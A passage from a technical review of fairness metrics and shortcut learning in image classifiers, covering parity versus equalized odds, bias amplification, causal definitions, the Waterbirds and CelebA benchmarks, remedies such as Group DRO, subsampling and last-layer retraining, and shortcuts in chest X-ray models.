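where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the groups' base rates. The gap vanishes only if the base rates are equal or the two error-related rates are, and a model whose true- and false-positive rates are equal is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues prove the same incompatibility and illustrate it with a bank that selects 30% of each group, whether or not the applicants will repay. This useless policy satisfies both parity and equalized odds. Its accuracy, by the counts they give, is 57% for the older applicants and 66% for the younger, because rejecting most people is more often correct in a group where few will repay. Differences in base rate can therefore distort the accuracy gap too.

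Li and colleagues support their objection to using true- and false-positive-rate gaps for Type II bias by citing Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*. That paper does criticise those metrics, but it does not recommend parity instead. It notes that parity rules out perfect accuracy when the true base rates differ, and proposes a form of bias amplification that allows for them. For one class and two groups, where the class is more common in group $a$, the measure is

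$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(P(\hat Y{=}1|a)-P(\hat Y{=}1|b)\big)-\big(P(Y{=}1|a)-P(Y{=}1|b)\big)\Big]$$

The metric is half the amount by which the difference in predictions exceeds the true difference. In the paper's example, 75% of the women in a set of pictures are painting and 25% of the men are. Suppose a model classifies every man correctly. If it labels all the women as painting, it scores 0.125, and if it labels only half of them as painting, all correctly, it scores −0.125. The accuracy gap is 25 points in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model has exaggerated the stereotype or reduced it. The false-positive-rate gap detects only the exaggeration, and the true-positive-rate gap only the reduction. This is a good reason not to report any one of these metrics alone, but a weaker objection to reporting both rate gaps with their signs, since together they distinguish the two models.

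Bias amplification treats the correlation in the reference data as correct, which Wang and Russakovsky consider wrong for tasks such as predicting crime, where the labels come from arrest records. They scored COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to assess defendants, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold but a large false-positive-rate gap between two racial groups. The metric also fails when the reference data are perfectly balanced. In a simulation, *DPA* (2024) found that the score then stays at zero whatever the model does. Without a correlation to set the direction, the formula gives both groups the same sign, and equal and opposite errors cancel. Anyone who applies the metric to a balanced test set has to take the direction from the skewed training data.

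### The sign of a shortcut in causal terms

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a definition closer to what people mean by a shortcut. A model ignores an attribute if its prediction would have been the same if only that attribute had been different. Most datasets don't include the altered version of each image, although CIFAR-10S does, with colour and grey copies of each test photograph. They therefore worked out which statistical pattern a model that ignores the attribute must show in ordinary data, and found that it depends on how the data were generated.

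| Origin of the data | Pattern the model must show |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Equalized odds |
| The input causes the label, and a common cause links label and attribute | Demographic parity |
| The input causes the label, selection into the dataset links label and attribute, and the link is purely spurious | Equalized odds |

Their own examples are texts. In film reviews, the label comes first because the star rating shapes what the reviewer writes. When the label is how many readers marked a product review as helpful, the input comes first because the review's wording affects that number.

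Most image classification tasks belong in the first row, because the class affects the image. For example, pneumonia changes an X-ray, and a bird's species determines its shape. Within one class, the features that depend only on the class have the same distribution in every attribute group. A model that relies only on these features has the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group, but it predicts the class more often in groups where the class is more common. A violation of equalized odds is therefore a better warning sign than a parity gap, which on unbalanced data may reflect only a difference in prevalence.

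Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study settings like chest X-rays, where disease and sex both affect the image. They consider models whose average loss stays the same however strongly sex and disease correlate, and prove that the best of these satisfies equalized odds and, unless sex and disease are independent, violates demographic parity.

They also trained a network towards parity on data in which 30% of the patients had pneumonia, 90% of those patients were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men. About 79% of the women and 5% of the men were therefore ill, so a perfect diagnosis would have a parity gap of 75 points. The network came to depend on sex in the opposite direction. To even out its predictions, it had to offset a real difference in prevalence, which it could only do by using the patient's sex.

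The most reliable method in the experiment nevertheless used parity. It first weighted the images so that sex and disease became independent, then penalised differences between the sexes in the network's features. This brought the model closer to equalized odds than penalising the differences separately within each class, which left too few images in each training batch for a stable estimate. The method lost some accuracy on test data with the original correlation. Parity can therefore be a reasonable target once the data have equal base rates, but using it before then can be harmful.

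The proof assumes that sex and disease do not interact much in the image. Makar and D'Amour mention electrocardiograms as a counterexample, because heart disease looks very different in children and in adults. Scarcity does the most harm in such cases, and they also make it harder to say whether a classifier "uses the attribute". The scarcity classifier applies one threshold and does not take $A$ as an input. But the recipe subtracts 1 from $u$ for members of the minority, so changing a positive example's group would turn a correct prediction into a miss about half the time. In causal terms, the prediction does depend on the attribute. A photograph has no separate entry for sex or skin type, so the network gets all its information about them from the pixels. An equalized-odds gap can therefore show that the attribute affects the predictions without showing that the network learned a correlation.

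Satisfying equalized odds does not prove that a model ignores the attribute. Veitch and colleagues stress that their patterns are necessary but not sufficient for this, because a model's predictions can match across groups on average while the model still treats individuals differently.

Parity is the right test when the labels are distorted. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider a tool that predicts reoffending from records of prosecuted crime. Suppose a person's race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether the person commits one. Under their assumptions, race then has no effect on a model's predictions exactly when the model satisfies parity. If instead the label and the attribute both affect which cases enter the dataset, the equivalent condition is equalized odds. If the inputs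 and the attribute affect which cases enter, the condition is calibration, which requires that equal predictions be correct equally often in each group.

Image labels can be distorted too. If annotators label men's faces angry more readily than women's, a model that reproduces their labels exactly will satisfy equalized odds measured against those labels. Measuring the parity gap would at least show the difference in how often the model predicts anger for men and women.

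### Choosing metrics

Li and colleagues use parity to measure Type II bias, and there is a good case for doing so. Parity can be computed without correct labels, which Bargh and colleagues give as the reason that many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of discrimination. Parity also suits the common example of loan approval, since a bank seldom learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

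The base-rate objection also doesn't apply to their experiments on photographs. The test set has cells of equal size, so a parity gap can only come from mistakes, and it separates over-prediction from poor recognition better than a true-positive-rate gap does. Restricting the definition to test data with equal base rates would stop it from counting a perfect classifier as biased, but the definition would still overlap with Type I.

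Balancing the data does not fix bad labels. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study of hiring data in which resampling to equal base rates appeared to achieve parity. When the researchers measured the outcome with data from an audit study, a disparity of about 10% remained.

These results suggest the following procedure for a two-class model:

1. **Check the labels.** If they are missing, or if the attribute probably influenced them, report the parity gap together with whatever is known about the true base rates. The remaining steps need labels that can be trusted.
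2. **Report the true- and false-positive rates for every attribute group.** A single summary can mislead. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compare five face-recognition systems on Asian faces. One recognised 65.0% of the women and 79.8% of the men, which is the largest difference of the five but the smallest ratio between error rates.
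3. **State the threshold, and repeat the training.** Wang and Russakovsky cut an older bias-amplification score from 0.040 to 0.001 merely by moving a threshold. They also found that false-positive-rate gaps vary a good deal between equally accurate training runs, and that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers gave no error bars.
4. **Compute the accuracy gap and the parity gap as if half of each group were positive**, using the two formulas for $p=\tfrac12$. This needs enough test images in every cell, but not equal numbers of them.
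5. **Compare the result with the training set.** A parity gap in the same direction as a correlation in the training data suggests a shortcut. An accuracy gap without a parity gap suggests that the group is scarce or harder to classify. If both gaps are large, as they are for the scarcity classifier, the metrics cannot settle the cause. Changing the attribute in the test images shows whether it affects the predictions, and retraining on data without the correlation shows whether the correlation was responsible.

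## Waterbirds and blond hair, where both biases occur

Waterbirds and CelebA are the image datasets researchers most often use to test remedies for shortcuts. Both are known as benchmarks for spurious correlation, and so for Type II bias. But each also has very few images for at least one combination of class and attribute, and one class several times larger than the other. A method can therefore score higher on them without doing much about the correlation.

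### The datasets cell by cell

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. The cell counts below come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, whose table has the names of the Waterbirds classes and backgrounds swapped.

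| Waterbirds | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Only 25.9% of the images have a water background and 23.2% show a waterbird, so both the attribute and the classes are unbalanced. The correlation between background and class is much more extreme, since 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds. By the measures in the first section, the background has a normalised entropy of 0.82, which indicates mild scarcity. Its normalised mutual information with the class is 0.67, close to the 0.71 of the hypothetical correlated set.

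The CelebA benchmark uses the task from the previous section, recognising blond hair in celebrity portraits, with sex as the attribute.

| CelebA | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Men make up 42% of the CelebA portraits, so neither sex is scarce, but blond people make up only 14.9%. Only 2.0% of the men are blond, against 24.2% of the women, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is weak evidence for it. The normalised mutual information between sex and hair colour is only 0.11. Yang and colleagues therefore list Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, and CelebA as having only a spurious correlation and class imbalance.

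The shortcut is also much more accurate on Waterbirds than on CelebA. On Waterbirds, predicting the class from the background alone is right for 95.0% of the training images, while always answering "landbird" is right for 76.8%. On CelebA, the rule "women are blond and men are not" is right for only 55.1%, far worse than the 85.1% for never answering "blond". Sex therefore can't replace hair colour as a cue on CelebA, and can only change the prediction when the hair is hard to judge.

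Standard training nevertheless fails on both. The 2019 networks reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but their worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. (The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a figure near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 points.)

### Why the number of counterexamples matters

In a dataset with a 95% correlation, 5% of the images are counterexamples, but how many images that is depends on the size of the dataset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds, keeping the number of training steps the same. As the subsets got smaller, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of Waterbirds has about the same correlation as the full dataset, but only about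 six images of waterbirds on land.

A large network can memorise so few images. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting the images so that every cell counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst cell. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%, although their average accuracy was better. The error was highest on blond men, even though the wide networks had correctly classified every image of a blond man in the training set.

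Their explanation is that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising. Suppose, for example, that one in ten birds in Waterbirds is hard to recognise from the bird alone, and that this share is the same on every background. A network that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 birds on the wrong background, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise the birds that are hard to recognise. Now suppose we discard images at random until every cell has 56.

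| Training set | To memorise when using the background | To memorise when using the bird |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,795 images | 240 | about 480 |
| 224 images, 56 per cell | 112 | about 22 |

For a model trained on the full set, using the background as a shortcut is easier than recognizing the bird, while the reverse is true on the small balanced set. On the full set, the shortcut is the easier solution whenever more than 5% of the birds are unclear.

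For a linear model with many random "noise" inputs that it can use for memorising, Sagawa and colleagues turned this into a proof. Training such a model to the end yields the solution with the smallest squared weights, $\|w\|^2$, among those that fit all the data with a fixed margin. They showed that

$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \gamma_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{genuine}}\|^2 \ge \gamma_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

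where $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of counterexamples, $\sigma^2$ the size of the noise, and the $\gamma$s constants. The cost of the shortcut grows with the number of counterexamples, and the cost of the genuine feature grows with the size of the whole dataset. The theorem covers only extreme cases, with at most one counterexample in about 2,000 examples. In simulations, though, one in ten was enough. Large models then got about 55% of their worst cell wrong, against 28.5% for the best small model. With equal cells, large models did better than small ones.

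This account assumes that the genuine feature is noisy, so that relying on it also requires memorising. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that shortcuts persist even without this noise. They divided handwritten digits into two classes and represented each image with enough numbers that a straight boundary could separate the classes perfectly. They then added one more number, a "background colour" correlated with the class. As the correlation rose, accuracy on test images with reversed colours fell steadily, although the classifier did not need the colour to separate the classes.

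One proposed cause is geometric skew. The more varied images a linear classifier must separate by shape, the larger the weights it needs, so separating only the few counterexamples to the colour shortcut by shape takes smaller weights than separating the whole dataset. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses colour for the majority and just enough shape to correct the exceptions. In a toy dataset where all the images in a cell are identical, this advantage disappears and the same kind of classifier ignores the colour. The other proposed cause, statistical skew, is that gradient descent learns the shortcut early and unlearns it extremely slowly.

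### Class imbalance and shortcuts

Waterbirds and CelebA also have a small class, which may by itself encourage shortcuts, as Hackstein and Bender (2025) argue in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*. In their argument, a feature that is present in half of all images, regardless of class, has a $2^{1-n}$ chance of having the same value in all $n$ images of the small class, which is 1 in 512 for ten images. Among 1,000 such features, about two would look like perfect markers of the class by accident. More images of the large class help at first, because half of them also have the feature, which shows that it doesn't distinguish the classes.

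They tested the last point on microscope images of tissue, with 100 images in the small class. The shortcut was the hospital an image came from. One hospital supplied 90% of the images in the small class and 10% of those in the large one. Average accuracy over the four combinations of class and hospital was lowest when the classes were equal in size, rose as they added images to the large class, and fell when that class was 30 times as large as the small one. The experiment supports their account of what the extra images do, but it is weaker evidence that imbalance creates shortcuts, because they put the shortcut in the data.

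A July 2026 result seems to point the other way. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even. Of the two-layer models with two attention heads, 77% learned the true rule perfectly when the shortcut was right for 90% of the training sequences, compared with none when it was right for 50%.

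"Imbalance" here means the share of examples that follow the shortcut, not class sizes. At 50% the shortcut carries no information, so those models failed because they didn't learn a difficult rule, not because they relied on the shortcut. One-layer models with one head got worse as the shortcut's share rose, with 33% succeeding at 50% and none at 90%. The training sets had 16,384 sequences, which leaves more than 1,600 counterexamples even at 90%. These results don't justify unbalancing a set of photographs that has 56 counterexamples.

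### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds to test a training method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises the average loss in whichever cell currently has the highest:

$$\min_f \; \max_{y,\,a} \; \frac{1}{n_{y,a}}\sum_{i \in \text{cell } (y,a)} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

where $n_{y,a}$ is the number of images in the cell. Switching abruptly from one cell to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm gives each cell a weight $q$, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it draws images from a randomly chosen cell, multiplies that cell's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed, and rescales all the weights. It then updates the network with the gradient from those images multiplied by the cell's weight. Cells with a high loss gain influence until their loss comes down.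 The method needs the attribute value of every training image, though not of the images it later classifies.

This is not enough by itself, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any cell, which leaves little to improve in the worst one. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

| How training was limited | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
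|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to the end | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Best settings found for each method | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |

The penalty and the single pass both stop the network from memorising the training data. Standard training then leaves high error on the small cells, whereas Group DRO can't neglect them because it minimises the loss on the worst-performing group.

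The best settings on Waterbirds also add $C/\sqrt{n_{y,a}}$ to each cell's loss, which makes the method put more weight on small cells. Sagawa and colleagues added this term because, even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest cell was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

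Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. These averages are calculated as if the test data shared the training set's correlation, so some loss is expected. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, that using a spurious feature can lower the error on such data.

Group DRO worked surprisingly well with labels for the wrong attribute, though someone still has to guess roughly what the shortcut is. One CelebA experiment replaced sex with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 cells. Worst-group accuracy over the four original cells was 78.9%, down from 86.7% with the correct labels but still about twice that of standard training.

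### Finding the counterexamples without attribute labels

Labelling the attribute in every training image is expensive, and impossible if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Two well-known methods instead use a network's mistakes to look for the counterexamples. Both rely on the shortcut being easier to learn than the genuine feature.

Nam and colleagues, whose experiments with coloured digits came up earlier, based their method Learning from Failure on that assumption. It trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that emphasises images it already classifies confidently, which strengthens its reliance on whatever it learned first. The second is the one meant for use, and its training weights each image by

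$$W = \frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\text{biased}} + \ell_{\text{main}}}$$

where the two losses are those of the first and second network on that image. Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.9 on two images. If the first network has a loss of 0.1 on a bias-aligned image, that image gets a weight of 0.1. If it has a loss of 2.7 on a bias-conflicting one, that image gets 0.75.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) does the two steps in sequence. It trains a first network in the standard way for a short time and records which training images the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network from scratch on a dataset that repeats those images many times. Idrissi and colleagues tried between 4 and 100 repeats.

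A network's mistakes are an imperfect guide to the counterexamples. Dharmasiri and colleagues ranked the Waterbirds training images by how often a network learned and then forgot them. This ranking detected bias-conflicting images with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. But networks also make mistakes on blurred, mislabelled or unusual images. On CelebA, where few people are blond, an early network probably misses many blond women too, and repeating their images in training would not weaken the link between blond hair and sex.

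Neither method entirely avoids attribute labels. *Just Train Twice* assumes they may be available for a small validation set, which is used to choose settings such as the length of the first stage.

### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far change how the whole network trains. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), instead freezes the feature extractor of a network that has gone through standard training. It then trains a new final layer on a small set of images with cells of equal size. Only this set needs attribute labels.

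DFR is based on the premise that a network with standard training learns to recognise the bird as well as the background, and that the fault lies in how the final layer combines them. If so, fitting a linear classifier is enough to correct a shortcut, and this is fast and needs few images. The reported improvement in worst-group accuracy supports the premise, as does the theory mentioned earlier, in which a network eventually learns the true rule while keeping the shortcut. But DFR can't supply features that the extractor never learned, so it suits spurious correlations better than severely underrepresented groups.

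In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical images and examined why it works. They agreed that it can improve accuracy on the worst cell, but found that the retrained model was still susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Simple balancing

Subsampling, the crudest remedy, discards images at random until every cell is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 images of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. By the count given earlier, it should also remove the incentive to memorise. In the 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a large network trained on the subsampled CelebA misclassified 15.1% of the images in its worst cell, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the images with the cells reweighted.

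Reweighting keeps every image, so it does not change the number of images a network would have to memorise. For linear models that can fit all the data, training to convergence gives the same classifier with or without the weights. Reweighting therefore needs a small model, strong regularisation or early stopping.

Idrissi and colleagues compared these simple methods with the more elaborate ones. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, repeated each combination five times, and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations.

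| Method | Attribute labels for training images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 |
| Subsampling by class | no | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 |
| Reweighting by class | no | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 |
| Reweighting by cell | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling by cell | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
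| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

The three methods that use attribute labels did not differ significantly on either dataset, and subsampling by cell was about seven times as fast as Group DRO.

The most surprising figures are in the first row, where standard training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in the 2019 paper. Both teams used the same type of network and chose their models by worst-group accuracy, but Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size freely. Better settings probably account for much of the difference, which is larger than the gap between any two methods in the table. A paper that compares a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline can therefore report a big improvement that comes mostly from the tuning.

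Tuning by worst-group accuracy requires attribute labels for the validation images, whatever the method, so the "no" in the second column applies only to the training images. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points across four benchmarks, two of them text datasets.

The rows on classes help to separate the effect of class imbalance from that of the correlation, because reweighting by class does not address the correlation. On CelebA, it gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.6 for reweighting by cell. On Waterbirds, it gained only 0.6, compared with 2.1. The standard deviations are too large to attribute precise shares of the gains, but class imbalance seems to be a substantial part of the problem on CelebA. Subsampling by class did worse than standard training on Waterbirds, which makes sense because it leaves the 95%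 correlation unchanged and discards about 130 of the 184 landbirds on water.

### Are the benchmarks realistic?

In Waterbirds, every image has a background that strongly suggests one class. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real data are seldom like that. They describe a dataset with two numbers. The magnitude of an attribute value measures how far knowing it changes the mix of classes:

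$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$$

The prevalence is the share of images whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 1 for the existing benchmarks, meaning every image carried a biased attribute value. It was 0.08 for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and 0.15 for the link between race and risk score in the COMPAS records.

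The formula, applied to the cell counts above with natural logarithms, gives 0.43 for land backgrounds and 0.96 for water backgrounds. For CelebA it gives 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women, so only the men's portraits count as biased and the prevalence is 0.42. The criticism applies much more to Waterbirds than to CelebA, which Kuang and colleagues treat as a real-world dataset. Two examples, one of them a table of court records, are weak evidence about real data in general. But Kuang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence. In a two-class task, both values of an attribute can be strongly biased only if the attribute splits the data in nearly the same proportions as the classes do. Waterbirds meets this condition by design, with 74% land backgrounds and 77% landbirds.

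The difference affects methods that look for a network's mistakes. Kuang and colleagues tested Learning from Failure on coloured digits with different kinds of bias. The table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting images, except in the last row, which gives overall accuracy after training on an unbiased set.

| Bias in the training set | Standard training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, in every image | 48.5% | 65.6% |
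| Strong, in few images | 85.2% | 58.0% |
| Weak, in few images | 91.1% | 68.4% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% |

Learning from Failure helped only in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmarks. When most images have no biased attribute value, the first network learns to classify them by their genuine features, so its loss on them becomes small. The formula for $W$ therefore gives these images little weight in training the second network, although they are the best examples to learn from.

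To solve this, Kuang and colleagues cut each image into patches and shuffle them before passing it to the first network. Shuffling destroys shapes but leaves colours and textures, so the network can learn little except the shortcut. Accuracy rose to 90.6% in the second row and 91.0% in the third. The method requires knowing that shape is the genuine feature, and it would be less suitable if the shortcut were a shape. In their CelebA experiments, shuffling raised the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice from 73.1% to 81.6%. Group DRO, which used the attribute labels, reached 91.5%.

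### Correcting a finished model

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, published in 2026, describes a method for removing shortcuts from models that can no longer be retrained. It uses images with class labels but no attribute labels. The method breaks a network's internal activity down into about ten "concepts", such as a bird's body or open water. For each misclassified image, it calculates how that activity would have to change to correct the prediction. An image of a waterbird that the network missed already shows a waterbird's body but lacks the water, so a concept that the corrections keep adding to missed waterbirds, and removing from landbirds mistaken for them, is probably a shortcut.

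Suppressing the suspicious concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without changing the network's weights. The concepts were clearly backgrounds on Waterbirds, but on CelebA they correlated only loosely with sex, at 0.4 or less. Either the method does not isolate an attribute as diffuse as sex well, or the network uses a somewhat different attribute.

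### Checking where a model looks

Worst-group accuracy shows that a cell does badly without showing why. A network that misclassifies landbirds on water might be using the whole background, or a boat in it. If such birds usually appeared in flight, it might even be looking at the bird and failing to recognise the pose. (Waterbirds rules out the last explanation, because the birds were cut out and pasted.)

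Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, developed a measure for telling such cases apart. It starts from attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. They compare two maps, $M$ and $N$, each scaled so that its values add up to 1:

$$\text{Attention IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i} M_i N_i}{\sum_{i} \left(\frac{M_i+N_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

The sums run over the positions $i$ in the image. The score is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. For example, an image might have four squares, with the bird in one of them. If half of the network's attention is on the bird and half is on one other square, the score against the bird's outline is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. If the attention is spread evenly over all four squares, the score is 0.57.

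They first checked the measure on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the birds had the matching background, training 20 networks on each. As expected, the networks focused less on the bird as the correlation rose. Their score against the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and their worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%.

Because CelebA has no region that shows a person's sex, Serianni and colleagues compared the map for each attribute with the map from the same network's prediction of sex. Blond hair scored 0.72 and wavy hair 0.65, although the two are about equally correlated with sex in the predictions. They then trained networks on subsets in which the correlation with sex was weaker or stronger. The score for wavy hair closely followed the correlation, while the score for blond hair did not change.

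They suspect that some unlabelled property correlates with both blond hair and sex. If so, balancing CelebA by sex, as Group DRO and subsampling do, would miss part of the problem. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that a blond-hair classifier remained more accurate on women after training on equal numbers of women and men.

A network predicting hair colour may attend to the area around the eyes because blond people often have fair eyebrows, rather than because that area indicates sex. An attention map shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not which features in those parts. Eyeglasses had a high score of 0.86 despite a weak correlation with sex, because the eyes are informative about both. When the researchers trained a network to predict sex using only images of people with glasses, its attention was mainly on the mouth. A more direct test would be to recolour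 the eyebrows or lengthen the hair and check whether the prediction changes.

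## Chest X-ray classifiers and a test for shortcuts

When a classifier does worse on one group of patients, the cause may be too few images of that group, a shortcut, or something else. Researchers have studied these causes most closely on chest X-rays, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them with disease labels and the patients' age and sex. They mostly measure performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots a model's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold varies. AUC is the probability that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it.

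AUC needs no threshold, but it can hide a bias when researchers calculate it separately for each group. If a model adds the same amount to every man's score, the order of the men's scores stays the same, and so does the AUC among men. At a fixed threshold, the model might then diagnose far too many men without an AUC gap between the sexes. An AUC gap means the model ranks one group's images less accurately, which is closer to the harm expected when a group is underrepresented.

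### Varying the share of women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of underrepresenting one sex in the training data. They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, to detect 14 diseases, using images from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dataset of 112,120 X-rays. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each disease, so sex did not help predict the diagnosis.

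Models trained only on men had a lower AUC on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. With a 25% share, the average AUC for the minority sex was still significantly lower than after balanced training. But balanced training was as good for each sex as training on that sex alone, with no significant difference. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore did women no detectable harm, while replacing three quarters did. The pattern also held for two other networks and for CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. (Significance over 20 repeated runs shows that a difference is consistent, not that it is large.)

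Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to anatomical differences between the images. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, a 2022 paper on COVID-19 screening, suggests that breasts may have this effect by changing the patient's posture during the scan or producing shadows that look like disease.

Later results suggest that milder or different imbalances do not always produce a gap. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained the same type of network on CheXpert, where 41% of the scans show women, and on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, where 47% do. The AUC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 0.87 for women and 0.86 for men on CheXpert, and 0.91 for women and 0.89 for men on MIMIC-CXR. Asian patients supplied only 4% of the MIMIC-CXR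 scans and White patients 77%, but the AUC was 0.90 for Asian patients and 0.89 for White patients.

That 4% still amounts to 4,248 training images, and what a network learns from White patients' lungs may carry over well. The study designs also differ. Larrazabal and colleagues compared results for the same sex under different training mixes, while Glocker and colleagues compared two groups under one mix. The second design cannot show whether the classifier would have done even better on Asian patients with more of their images in training.

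A gap can also appear when the test data are balanced. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a July 2026 audit of pneumonia detection, used a test set balanced by both sex and diagnosis and found modestly better results for men. This balance rules out unequal base rates as the explanation, but several others remain.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a shortcut unrelated to the patient's body. They trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The table gives the classifiers' AUCs.

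| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images but no more than 0.805 on either hospital's images alone. A model can score higher on the combined test by recognising the hospital, because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is enough to give an AUC of 0.861.

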